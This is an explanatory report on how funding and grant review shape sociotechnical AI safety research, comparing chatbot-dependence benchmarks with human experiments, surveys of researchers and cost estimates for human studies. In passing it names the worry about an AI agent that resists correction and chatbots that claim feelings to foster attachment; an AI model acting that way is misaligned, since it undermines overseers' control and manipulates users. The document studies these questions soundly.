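# Funding for sociotechnical and human-centred AI safety research, and how grant review shapes its disciplines

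## What sociotechnical safety research is and who pays for AI safety

AI safety is research aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Technical AI safety research focuses on the models themselves. Researchers train them to do what people intend, examine the computations inside them, attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and score their answers on standard sets of tests (benchmarks). Sociotechnical research treats harm as arising from a system together with its users, institutions and setting. It draws on psychology, sociology and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers). Both kinds of research depend on grants, salaries and company budgets, so funders have a large say in which studies take place.

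Two studies with four authors in common examined emotional dependence on chatbots in very different ways. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models without any real users. One language model played the user, either a teenager or an adult, in conversations of up to six turns, and another judged from each transcript whether a given behaviour had occurred. The benchmark covers 809 behaviours, including a set of 15 on emotional dependence. Twelve of these are things a chatbot should avoid, such as using pet names or claiming to have feelings, and three are things it should do, such as giving emotional support without professing affection. The models did the desirable things in 62.8 per cent of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in only 35.0 per cent.

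In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 981 people who were asked to talk to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to one of three types of conversation. They measured dependence on a five-point scale, covering how much participants felt they needed the chatbot and how much separation from it distressed them. Participants who spent more time with it each day were more dependent at the end, after adjusting for their starting scores. This is only a correlation, since participants chose how long to talk and some may have talked longer because they were growing attached. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

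The comparison between voice and text produced something that a transcript would hardly have suggested. With daily time held constant, people who had the expressive voice, which ran on instructions to be more emotionally engaging, ended up less dependent than people who typed, although the advantage faded with heavy use. (Even this is not a clean experimental result. The expressive voice led people to talk longer, 6.16 minutes a day against 4.35 for text, so adjusting for time undoes part of the randomisation.)

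The benchmark can put ten models through the same scenarios and repeat the test when a new model comes out. It shows what models write when a user pushes them. The simulated user had instructions to persist after a refusal, and internal reviewers judged the pressure significant or extreme in 70.9 per cent of the conversations they sampled. Outside experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed, but they were judging only transcripts. The benchmark cannot show that pet names make anybody dependent. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. The experiment measured dependence in actual people, but it covered only one model for one month, and OpenAI has since released several newer generations.

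Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether simulated users can replace real ones in measuring a human decision, in this case whether to rely on an AI's answer. An earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., had shown 50 people the opening of an AI's answer and asked whether they would use it or look the matter up themselves. When an answer about college mathematics began with strong certainty, people chose to rely on it 90.1 per cent of the time. One language model in the participant's place did so 5.2 per cent of the time, another did so 94.8 per cent of the time, and a third never did. Even the best model, when asked in a different way, missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Better stand-ins may exist, since the audit covered a single task and its open models were much less capable than the one that plays the user in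 ImpactBench. Researchers who use simulated users should still check them against real people.

Over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output without proper checking, depends on the user as well as the answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists influences including a low inclination to effortful thought, a trusting disposition, expertise and lack of time. In the experiment behind *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner specifically when it gave them wrong information, even though 87 per cent of them used a fact-checking tool at least once.

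### Subject and method

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and asked each to choose a primary area from four options. The table lists these areas, with an example question about emotional dependence added to each. Alignment, in the top row, means getting a model to pursue what people intend, and interpretability means working out how it arrives at its outputs.

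| Primary area | What it covers | Respondents | A question about emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Model training and evaluation, alignment, interpretability, proofs | 32 | Can training stop a model from claiming to have feelings? |
| Sociotechnical | Psychology, human-computer interaction, science and technology studies, empirical work on ethics and fairness, social science | 26 | Which users become dependent, and in what circumstances? |
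| Governance | Policy, law, economics | 25 | Should the law restrict companion chatbots for teenagers? |
| Normative | Philosophy, ethical theory, conceptual work | 10 | When is attachment to a machine a harm? |

The borders are loose, and 77 of the 93 identified with more than one area.

"Sociotechnical" describes a study's subject, while "human study" describes its method. A human study collects new data from people by experiment, survey, interview, observation or fieldwork. Bo and colleagues told their respondents that reusing a dataset of text people had already written does not count. A computational study gets its data from running models and collects no new data from people.

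Research on a sociotechnical subject does not require a human study. ImpactBench is about the effects of chatbots on people, but the only people involved are experts who check the benchmark's workings. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used language models to simulate users' queries and to score the replies on six behaviours, including encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. It found low to moderate support for human agency across the assistants tested.

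A study can also use human participants without having a sociotechnical subject. Companies hire people to attack models in red-teaming exercises, and researchers recruit people for experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. Bo and colleagues observe that such work treats people as parts of the evaluation pipeline. Uplift studies come closer to being sociotechnical. These experiments measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task, for instance whether novices with a chatbot do better at laboratory work than novices without one. They need participants, often many, but their subject may be little more than a dangerous capability of the model.

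The distinction affects any count of grants. A funder could double its spending on human studies by paying for uplift experiments, without supporting any more psychology or sociology. It could also take up sociotechnical subjects but fund only benchmarks.

### Three layers of evaluation

Studies can also be sorted by how much of a system's surroundings they examine. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed three layers of evaluation in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. Capability evaluation covers the AI system and its components, including its outputs, training data and filters. Human interaction evaluation covers the effects on people who use the system or encounter its output. Systemic impact evaluation covers the effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

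Their running example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Finding out whether anyone believes them requires a study of users, because belief depends on who is using the system, for what purpose, and whether the application labels synthetic content. Any loss of public trust in shared media also depends on a society's norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers, so experiments on individual users would not reveal it.

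The reasoning comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to assess each part of an industrial process for possible failures and add up the results. That approach fails in complex systems, where interactions between parts and people also cause accidents. Weidinger and colleagues argue that AI evaluation needs the same change of approach, because testing a model alone leaves out much of what determines whether anyone is harmed.

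Under this scheme, the emotional dependence benchmark belongs mainly to the capability layer, although its simulated user makes it look like an interaction study. The four-week experiment belongs to the human interaction layer. A study at the systemic layer might examine whether towns or age groups with heavy chatbot use become lonelier. Fang and colleagues found only a weak association between daily use and loneliness, but small effects matter at this layer. Weidinger and colleagues point out that harms too slight to detect in individual users can become clear across a whole system.

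The framework's October 2023 survey of the field found few evaluations outside the capability layer. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and the framework does not rank the layers by importance, so it gives funders no rule for dividing a budget.

### Broad and narrow definitions of safety

How much money goes to AI safety depends on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. The narrow definition covers misalignment (systems pursuing goals that people did not intend), misuse by people who want to do great damage, and other routes to catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked, but in practice treat algorithmic bias, privacy and misinformation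 as marginal or as part of another field.

The broad definition of AI safety would cover grants for interpretability, an uplift study on biological weapons, an experiment on emotional dependence, and an audit of bias in hiring software. The narrow definition would cover the first two but not the hiring audit. The dependence experiment might qualify, but the applicants would probably have to argue that attachment to chatbots makes people easier to manipulate on a large scale.

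The total spent on safety depends on which definition is used. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a country spends $80 million on alignment and interpretability and $40 million on bias, privacy and the effects of chatbots on their users. On the narrow definition, it spends $80 million on safety, nearly all of it technical. On the broad definition, it spends $120 million, a third of it on largely sociotechnical subjects. So the claim that safety funders neglect sociotechnical research may be true on the narrow definition but much weaker on the broad one.

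Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the broad definition because it would make people compare efforts to reduce harm on their merits, instead of excluding some from the start. A funder devoted to catastrophic risk can reply that its money is limited, that the worst outcomes would be irreversible, and that other people already pay for work on bias. This is a reasonable argument about priorities, but it does not require the narrow definition. The funder could call all four imaginary grants safety research and still fund the weapons study first, whereas the narrow definition excludes the hiring audit before anyone compares it with the others.

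In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed the published literature on AI safety in the broad sense. They searched two databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", followed citations from eleven influential works, and kept 383 papers after screening. They sorted these into eight types of risk. The most common was noisy data and outliers, followed by a lack of monitoring. "Undesirable behaviour", which includes the old worry about an agent that resists correction, was the least common. They conclude that safety research has long dealt with ordinary failures of existing systems, and they worry that equating it with existential risk will shut out researchers who do not share that concern.

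The review makes a good case that AI safety covers a broad range of risks, but a weaker case that it involves a broad range of disciplines. Most of the eight types are engineering problems, so a funder could adopt the broad definition and still spend almost everything on technical research. The emphasis on engineering is partly a product of the method. The search could miss a sociologist's paper on hiring software because it never used the word "robust", and the screening removed papers too closely tied to one application, as fieldwork often is. The search also ended on 1 November 2023 and missed most preprints and all of the online forums where researchers concerned with existential risk publish, which may help explain why undesirable behaviour came last.

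### Who pays

Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, describe AI safety and fair machine learning as communities with separate origins. AI safety formed around the fear that AI could endanger humanity, and attracted philanthropies concerned with existential risk, as well as industry leaders. Fairness research grew from evidence of bias in data-driven systems and from legal arguments about discrimination. Five kinds of funder now pay for work under one definition or the other.

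Philanthropies focused on catastrophic risk give away private wealth to make very large disasters less likely. The best known is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. These funders usually start from something close to the narrow definition, so a sociotechnical applicant will probably have to explain how the project relates to catastrophe.

Government AI institutes test advanced models and advise officials. Britain's AI Security Institute also funds outside research, including through its Alignment Project. Bo and colleagues cite this project as an example of a programme aimed at technical work.

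Research councils, such as the National Science Foundation in the United States, distribute public money across many sciences, mainly to universities and largely on the advice of other academics. They can end up paying for safety research without setting out to. For example, Bo, who wrote the survey with colleagues, held a general graduate scholarship administered through Canada's natural sciences and engineering council.

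AI companies pay for safety research by making grants to outsiders, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment Fast Grants, and by employing their own researchers. The experiment by Fang and colleagues had eleven authors, four of whom worked at OpenAI, and the three-layer framework's authors all worked at Google DeepMind. Lists of grants leave out these researchers' salaries, so they understate what companies spend on sociotechnical research. The companies also have a commercial interest in the findings.

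General foundations, such as Ford and MacArthur in the United States, took up AI because of their older concerns with civil rights, democracy and work. Much of what they support would count as safety research only under the broad definition.

### From call to award

Procedures differ a good deal between these funders, but most grants follow some version of this route:

1. The funder sets a budget and publishes a call for proposals, an invitation that states the topics, who may apply, the size of the awards and the criteria. Some funders accept applications all year, or approach researchers directly.
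2. Researchers decide whether to apply. They may have to send a short expression of interest before the funder invites a full proposal with a plan and a budget.
3. Staff remove applications that are ineligible or off topic.
4. A programme officer, an employee who assesses applications and recommends or makes grants, judges the rest. Elsewhere a review panel of outside experts scores or ranks them, and some funders use both.
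5. A director, a board or the donor takes the final decision.
6. The funder and the researcher's institution sign an agreement, and the money follows, often in instalments. A human study normally also needs approval from an ethics committee before anyone recruits participants.

Funders often describe the outcome by their success rate (the share of applications they fund) or their portfolio (all the grants they have made in a programme or period). Neither captures the second step, when researchers decide whether to apply. If a psychologist reads a call full of terms like "alignment" and "interpretability" and decides it is not for her, the success rate for psychologists does not change, and her absence from the portfolio looks the same as a rejection. Bo and colleagues suspect that technically worded calls put people off in this way, though their survey did not measure it. She may also be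 absent because she never planned a study with human participants.

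## How rarely safety researchers study people, and what stops them

Published papers are the best available record of how often safety researchers study people, but they omit studies that ran out of money, failed peer review or never got beyond an idea.

### Human studies in published research

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract. Ten conferences accepted the papers between 2020 and 2025, seven on machine learning or natural language processing and three on AI ethics. A first pass sorted the papers into four groups: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. A second pass dropped papers that mentioned safety or ethics only as a side note, and recorded the methods of the remaining 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

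Human studies appeared in 1.1 per cent of the safety papers, or about 24 papers in six years, and in 10.5 per cent of the ethics papers, or about 440. Automated metrics, which score a model's outputs without asking anyone, appeared in 93.8 per cent of safety papers and 68.5 per cent of ethics papers. Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, but the share of papers whose abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, even in one sentence, barely changed, from 10.6 per cent in 2020–2022 to 11.3 per cent in 2023–2025.

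Silva and Oduro were testing their argument that the dominant idea of safety leaves out harm to Black people. They predicted that safety researchers would rely on evidence measured on models, whereas the researchers who documented anti-Black harm had used evidence from people and institutions. Of the 77 papers that named Black or African-diaspora communities, all of them in the ethics group, 21 per cent drew on participants, 19 per cent on deployed systems and 14 per cent on audits. The prediction held, but how reliable the 1.1 per cent figure is depends on several choices in the method.

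The definition of safety matters most for the comparison with ethics. The classifying model had to treat safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Social bias in language models went under ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a problem of frontier safety. A study of how a biased chatbot affects job applicants would therefore usually count as ethics, whatever its authors called it, and the gap between the two fields is partly a product of the sorting. Pooling the two groups gets round this. On the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, both would count as safety, and human studies would make up about 7 per cent of the total. (This leaves out the reliability papers, which would probably pull the figure down.)

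A wider technical definition of safety would probably not turn up many more human studies. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted papers from many of the same conferences using a definition that included robustness and uncertainty. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that the earlier study classed as safety and found that their own first pass had put 63.1 per cent of them under reliability or general machine learning and only 9.6 per cent under ethics. The narrower definition therefore mostly excluded engineering papers, among which human studies are unlikely to be common.

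Counting from abstracts alone probably misses some human studies, because researchers who add a small user study to a paper about a training method may not mention it there. Asking people to rate a model's answers had a separate label, so the 1.1 per cent does not cover every safety paper that involves people. Silva and Oduro checked their model's labels against a second model's for several questions, such as whether an abstract mentions social harm, but they report no agreement figure for human studies. If the model missed a human study in one safety abstract in a hundred, the true share would be about 2.1 per cent, nearly double, but still only a fifth of the share in ethics.

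The choice of conferences may have a larger effect. It excludes journals, workshops, preprints, industry reports and the main venues for human-computer interaction, where someone who runs experiments on chatbot users would usually publish. The four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues circulated as a preprint, so it would not be counted. The choice also affects the comparison between safety and ethics. Machine learning and language conferences published 97.1 per cent of the safety papers but 65.8 per cent of the ethics papers, and the rest of the ethics papers came from conferences where social science is more common. Since Silva and Oduro do not compare the two fields' human studies within the same conferences, differences between the conferences may explain some of the tenfold gap.

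*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a smaller collection, comparing 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, some of them preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. Participatory methods, in which people affected by a system help to study or design it, were almost entirely absent from the safety papers. This makes it less likely that preprints contain a large amount of overlooked fieldwork. It is not a second estimate of the 1.1 per cent, because participatory work is only one kind of human study, and one author annotated the papers from their titles and abstracts.

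Some of this reflects AI research in general. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites McKee's finding that about 9 per cent of papers at two large AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, from 2021 to 2023 involved human data. "Human data" may well be a looser category than human studies, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

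### Why benchmarks spread more easily

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues had already found few evaluations beyond the capability layer. Ibrahim and colleagues draw on that survey and another review to describe the typical safety evaluation as a test of a single response to a prompt written by a researcher. When evaluations did involve people or several turns of conversation, the evaluators usually assumed a malicious user and tried to break the model rather than study ordinary use.

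Safety researchers rarely study people partly because benchmarks are easy to reuse. Weidinger and colleagues trace one test, introduced in 2019 to measure bias in the sentiment of generated text, through several generations of models. GPT-3's developers used a modified version, Gopher's developers ran the same analysis with more prompts, and PaLM 2's developers used Gopher's prompts to test toxicity in several languages. A team on a tight schedule can borrow a set of prompts, but it has to recruit people again to learn how they respond to its new model.

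Studying AI systems without human participants is convenient, but it can miss effects that occur in the user. Bo and colleagues give the example of explainable AI, a field that built tools to show how a model reached its answer and assumed they would help people make better decisions. When researchers finally tested the tools on people, after the field had invested heavily in them, they found that explanations could increase over-reliance and make decisions worse.

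Human studies can be used to improve benchmarks instead of replacing them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using experiments to find out which model behaviours affect people, then building automated tests for those behaviours. For example, if an experiment showed that users became more dependent when a model professed affection, a benchmark could count how often each new model does so. The experiment would give the benchmark the construct validity it otherwise lacks. Funders would need to pay for some human studies, but not for a new one with every model release.

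### How separate the research communities are

A technical researcher who wants to run an experiment on people usually needs a colleague who has run one. Roytburg and Miller examined how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They kept 6,442 of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, selecting those that contained relevant keywords and that a language model judged to be about safety or ethics. They then linked people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1 per cent were between authors in the same community, safety or ethics, a higher share than when they shuffled the community labels or rewired the links at random.

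Other results from the same network suggest that the separation between the two fields is real but less stark. By the keyword scores, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, just over half, had published work that mixed the vocabularies of both fields. Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors could be connected in five steps from co-author to co-author. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent could be, against 21.5 per cent in a network of the same shape with randomly assigned labels.

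The ties between the fields also depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest co-authorship paths between safety and ethics. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this dependence comes from how co-authorship works in general.

To measure engagement beyond co-authorship, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field. It classed 95.4 per cent of papers as disengaged. Three-quarters of ethics papers never referred to safety research, and 60 per cent of safety papers never referred to ethics. The researchers' own scores for a subset of papers at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they had looked at the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements. Even so, the share of disengaged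 papers is so high that a fair number of scoring errors would not change the finding that most papers engage little with the other field.

Neither analysis is specifically about human studies, since most ethics papers do not contain one either. A safety researcher could also find a psychologist who has never published at any of these conferences. But the separation makes it harder to find a suitable collaborator through colleagues. Consistent with this, technical researchers in the survey by Bo and colleagues reported collaborating across areas less often than sociotechnical or governance researchers did.

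### What researchers would like to do

Bo and colleagues asked the 93 researchers in their survey what they would have preferred to study, which published papers cannot show, and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly among people attending the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings the two communities together, and invited only those with some research record, such as one published paper or a senior post. They found the rest through social media posts and by searching for people who had written influential papers. Of the 93 respondents, 66 worked or studied in universities, 18 in non-profit organisations, seven in industry and two in government. All but eight were in North America or Europe.

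The survey asked how often respondents used various kinds of human research, from "never" to "always", and how far they would incorporate each kind in their work, from "definitely not" to "definitely". The kinds came in four pairs:

- quantitative and qualitative research
- laboratory and field studies
- experiments and observation
- representative samples and samples from a particular community

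Bo and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 4. Aspiration scored higher than practice in every discipline and for every kind of research. Sociotechnical researchers scored higher than technical researchers on both. Within the pairs, the only statistically significant preference was for doing field studies over laboratory studies.

The gap probably overstates how many proposals a funder could expect. One scale measures frequency and the other willingness, so a researcher who sometimes runs interviews and would definitely like to include them shows a gap even if she has no particular study in mind. The question about aspiration also asked how useful the methods would be "if incorporated", without mentioning the time or money they would take, and it is easier to approve of fieldwork if someone else will organise it. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that technical researchers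 have no interest in studying people.

### How technical researchers value human methods

Another part of the survey described four risks and asked how useful various methods would be for understanding and addressing each. Some methods involved people, such as testing a feature with users, and others did not, such as building a benchmark. For each respondent and risk, Bo and colleagues subtracted the usefulness rating for methods without people from the rating for methods with people. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that allows for some respondents giving consistently higher ratings than others.

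Sociotechnical researchers considering a serious present-day risk are estimated to favour human methods by 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The estimated preference is 0.38 points smaller if the risk is less serious, 0.33 smaller if it lies in the future, and 0.32 smaller if the respondent is a technical researcher (p = 0.017). The 0.24-point reduction for governance researchers was not statistically significant. Adding these estimates gives the following predictions, in which a positive number means a preference for human methods.

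| Risk in the survey | Seriousness and timing | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring | High, present | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Human extinction | High, future | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Loss of programming skills | Low, present | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Loss of linguistic diversity | Low, future | +0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues value human methods less than sociotechnical researchers do, but they still prefer them for biased decisions and rate the two kinds of method about equally for extinction and programming skills. Bo and colleagues conclude that technical researchers undervalue human methods, which is stronger than these estimates support. It also assumes that the sociotechnical researchers' ratings are right, which a survey of opinions cannot establish.

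The effects of seriousness and timing are less certain than the difference between disciplines. Each combination of seriousness and timing had only one scenario, so nobody can tell whether respondents favoured human methods less for extinction because it lies in the future or because the human methods offered were unappealing. Those methods appear to have been consulting expert red-teamers and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful systems. For biased decisions, one of the human options seems to have been analysing a large dataset of past decisions, which seems to conflict with the survey's rule that existing datasets do not count.

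### The barriers they reported

The survey then asked respondents how severely various obstacles had affected their ability to do human research. The analysis scores their answers from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time had the highest average score, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. The table compares some of these obstacles across the three larger disciplines.

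| Obstacle | Technical | Sociotechnical | Governance | All respondents | Significant difference between disciplines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | No |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | No |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | No |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.9 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.8 | 1.3 | Yes |
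| Ethics compliance | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.0 | Yes |

The resource obstacles (time, funding and participants) did not differ significantly between disciplines. Sociotechnical researchers, who do more of this work, rated lack of money almost exactly as technical researchers did. The disciplines parted over knowledge and habit: technical researchers were less sure how to run a human study, more inclined to use data that already existed, and more troubled by ethics approval. A larger research budget would not by itself solve those problems, though it could pay for a collaborator who knows the procedures. (With groups of only about 25 to 30 people, the survey could easily have missed moderate differences in funding, so it does not prove that the disciplines are equally short of money.)

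Doubts about the usefulness or robustness of human studies averaged only 1.2, and worries about careers and publication about 1. On these figures, scepticism is a smaller obstacle than lack of time. But the question applied only to people who thought it relevant to them, and researchers who consider human studies worthless have no reason to report obstacles to doing them.

The funding score is also hard to interpret because Bo and colleagues did not ask whether respondents had applied for money, to which funders, or with what result. A score of 4 could come from a researcher whose proposal three funders had rejected, or from one who had read the calls for proposals and decided not to apply. One interviewee did describe a neuroscience study, estimated to cost $300,000, that never ran after a major grant fell through. Silva and Oduro's analysis cannot supply the missing application data because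 it starts with papers that conferences have accepted. Neither source can show whether safety funders turn down human studies more often than technical ones.

The sample could bias the results in either direction. Bo and colleagues, who all do human research, argue that the people most resistant to it were the least likely to take part, so the disciplines probably differ more in how they value it than the survey measured. That is plausible, but people who had tried and failed to run a human study also had more reason than most to answer an unpaid survey on the subject, which would raise the barrier ratings.

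### Doubts about human studies, and pressure against them

The interviews suggest some reasons for the ratings. The 17 interviewees had volunteered for a further conversation, and ten had some experience of human research or of involving people in their work. Their accounts show how researchers come to avoid human studies but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Several objections concerned the quality of the research, and some of the sharpest came from people who want more human research. A policy manager at a non-profit organisation described existing trials of how people work with AI as "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". A sociotechnical researcher complained of studies whose methods did not answer their own questions, and a philosopher was unhappy with how experimenters measure trust in AI. These are again problems of construct validity, which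 critics more often raise about benchmarks, so replacing a benchmark with an experiment does not guarantee a better measure.

Speed and scale also make it difficult to study people. An industry researcher observed that companies update models too often for people to test every version. Another interviewee thought simulation might be the more practical way to study effects on large populations, but the poor performance of simulated users in Wang and Hu's audit is a reason for caution.

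Other objections had more to do with how unfamiliar the methods were. One technical student suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers, and some researchers disliked how messy data from people is. The sociotechnical researcher found it difficult to persuade colleagues that careful interviews with ten people can teach them anything, and blamed an obsession with scale. Uplift studies meet less resistance, and Bo and colleagues think this is because a controlled trial with a numerical result resembles the experiments that machine learning researchers already run. If so, a safety funder that begins to support human studies may well start with uplift studies, and interviews and fieldwork could remain as rare as before.

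Students also depend on their supervisors' approval. One said that her mentors opposed working with human subjects, and that a colleague in the middle of a large human study wanted to go back to benchmarks, which could produce a good result in a few months. Another described an adviser who cared only about improving benchmark scores and reaching artificial general intelligence. This student planned to work the questions that mattered into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. The thesis would probably count as technical work in a database of published papers.

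Prestige can also matter in a more personal way. A student in a highly theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would think "I am just here because I'm a woman" and dismiss the work as women's research. Her account is compatible with the survey's low average for career worries, because an obstacle that most respondents never face can still determine what a few of them study. Anyone who left the field because of it would also not have been at the conference to answer the survey.

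Reasonable doubts are hard to separate from prejudice here because the same person can hold both. A technical researcher who has read several weak experiments on trust in AI has some grounds for scepticism about the next one, but her scepticism becomes a bias if she forgives the same weakness in a benchmark. The survey did not test for this bias directly. That would require giving researchers studies of matched quality that differ only in method.

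Funders or conferences could also overcorrect. Bo and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for including people superficially to make research look valid. An applicant might, for instance, add a quick survey of thirty crowdworkers to a benchmark proposal because the call awards points for human participation. Bo and colleagues base their concern on interviewees' complaints about poor studies and similar warnings from elsewhere in machine learning, and they do not estimate how common the practice is. They advise against requiring human research from people who have not learned how to do it, and recommend joint supervision across departments and fellowship places for researchers who want to study people.

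## What human studies and computational studies cost

Human studies cost about three hundred times as much as computational studies, according to two estimates in the interviews by Bo and colleagues. A technical researcher said that the neuroscience study that never ran would have cost about $300,000. A student in sociotechnical research put computational work at "less than a thousand dollars per paper". Bo and colleagues rely on both figures when they advise funders to allow for the higher cost of human research.

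Each figure is one person's estimate, and the two projects have little in common. The $300,000 was the price of a fully developed proposal in a field that often needs expensive recording equipment. The student's figure cannot include anyone's salary, because a few months of a doctoral student's time costs far more than $1,000. It probably also leaves out computers the laboratory already owned and benchmarks somebody else had paid to build. A fair comparison would count the same items for both projects.

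### What goes into a budget

Participants' pay is the most visible cost of a human study, and it varies widely. Bo and colleagues did not pay their 93 survey respondents, while METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, paid software developers $50 an hour in its latest trial. Finding suitable people also costs money. One interviewee in Bo and colleagues' study needed people with very specific qualifications and had to recruit repeatedly because scammers kept answering. Others, who worked on health, had trouble reaching medical specialists and patients. A governance researcher warned that fieldwork depends on partnerships with outside organisations and might take ten times as long and produce a smaller study.

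Ethics review may cost little in fees at a university with its own committee, but researchers still have to be paid while they wait for approval. Non-profit organisations and companies often have no committee. A manager at one non-profit therefore pays for student fellowships at universities, which can provide the oversight.

Staff time can be nearly the whole cost of an interview study, but it is easy to overlook because nobody sends an invoice for it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes each, about two working days in total, but the team first had to approach 53 people, and two researchers then separately coded each transcript for themes.

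Computational studies need staff as well. Researchers also pay either for access to a company's model, usually priced by the amount of text it processes, or for processors to train and examine their own. Building a benchmark may also require specialists to write the questions and check that an automated judge scores the answers properly. A student who runs a public benchmark on a few models avoids most of these costs, so direct spending on a paper can be under $1,000.

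### How many people, and for how long

The number of participants depends mainly on the size of the effect that the researchers want to detect. They usually express it as *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Researchers also choose a significance level, commonly 5 per cent, which is the risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, and a power, commonly 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly

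n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. An effect of d = 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small, needs about 393 people in each group, or 786 in all. Halving the effect to 0.1 quadruples the number.

Suppose 786 members of the public each take part in a half-hour online study for $6. Their pay totals about $4,700. The table shows the total for the same number of people if the study needs specialists at $150 an hour, 20 hours of each person's time, or both.

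| Participants (786 in each case) | Half an hour each | 20 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public at $12 an hour | $4,700 | $189,000 |
| Specialists at $150 an hour | $59,000 | $2,358,000 |

Few funders would pay over $2 million for a single experiment's participants, so researchers who need specialists recruit fewer. Recruiting 100 specialists for 20 hours each costs $300,000, the same as the abandoned neuroscience study. But with 50 specialists in each group, the experiment has 80 per cent power only to detect effects of about d = 0.56 or larger.

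A study can need fewer people if each participant works both with and without the AI system. Researchers can then compare people with themselves, which removes much of the variation between individuals. When a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 196 people in total can give the same statistical power as 786 people split into two groups. This design suits short, separate tasks but not studies of laboratory skills or emotional dependence, because someone who has learned to grow cells or become attached to a chatbot cannot return to their starting point for the second half.

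Including salaries considerably narrows the cost gap between human and computational studies. The next table shows invented budgets for a study that runs an existing benchmark, the online experiment with 786 people, and the experiment with 100 specialists. Each staff member costs $6,000 a month. One person works on each of the first two projects, and two work on the third. The longer staff times include ethics review, and the budgets exclude university overheads.

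| Cost | Existing benchmark (4 months) | Online experiment (6 months) | Specialist experiment (12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $24,000 | $36,000 | $144,000 |
| Participants' pay | – | $4,700 | $300,000 |
| Recruitment and fraud checks | – | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Experts to check automated scoring | $1,500 | – | – |
| Model access and equipment | $1,000 | $500 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$26,500** | **$43,200** | **$474,000** |

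On these assumptions, the online experiment costs 1.6 times as much as the benchmark study, and the specialist experiment costs 18 times as much. Different salaries would change these ratios, but a human study would cost 300 times as much as a computational one only if it had expensive participants or equipment and the computational study had free labour.

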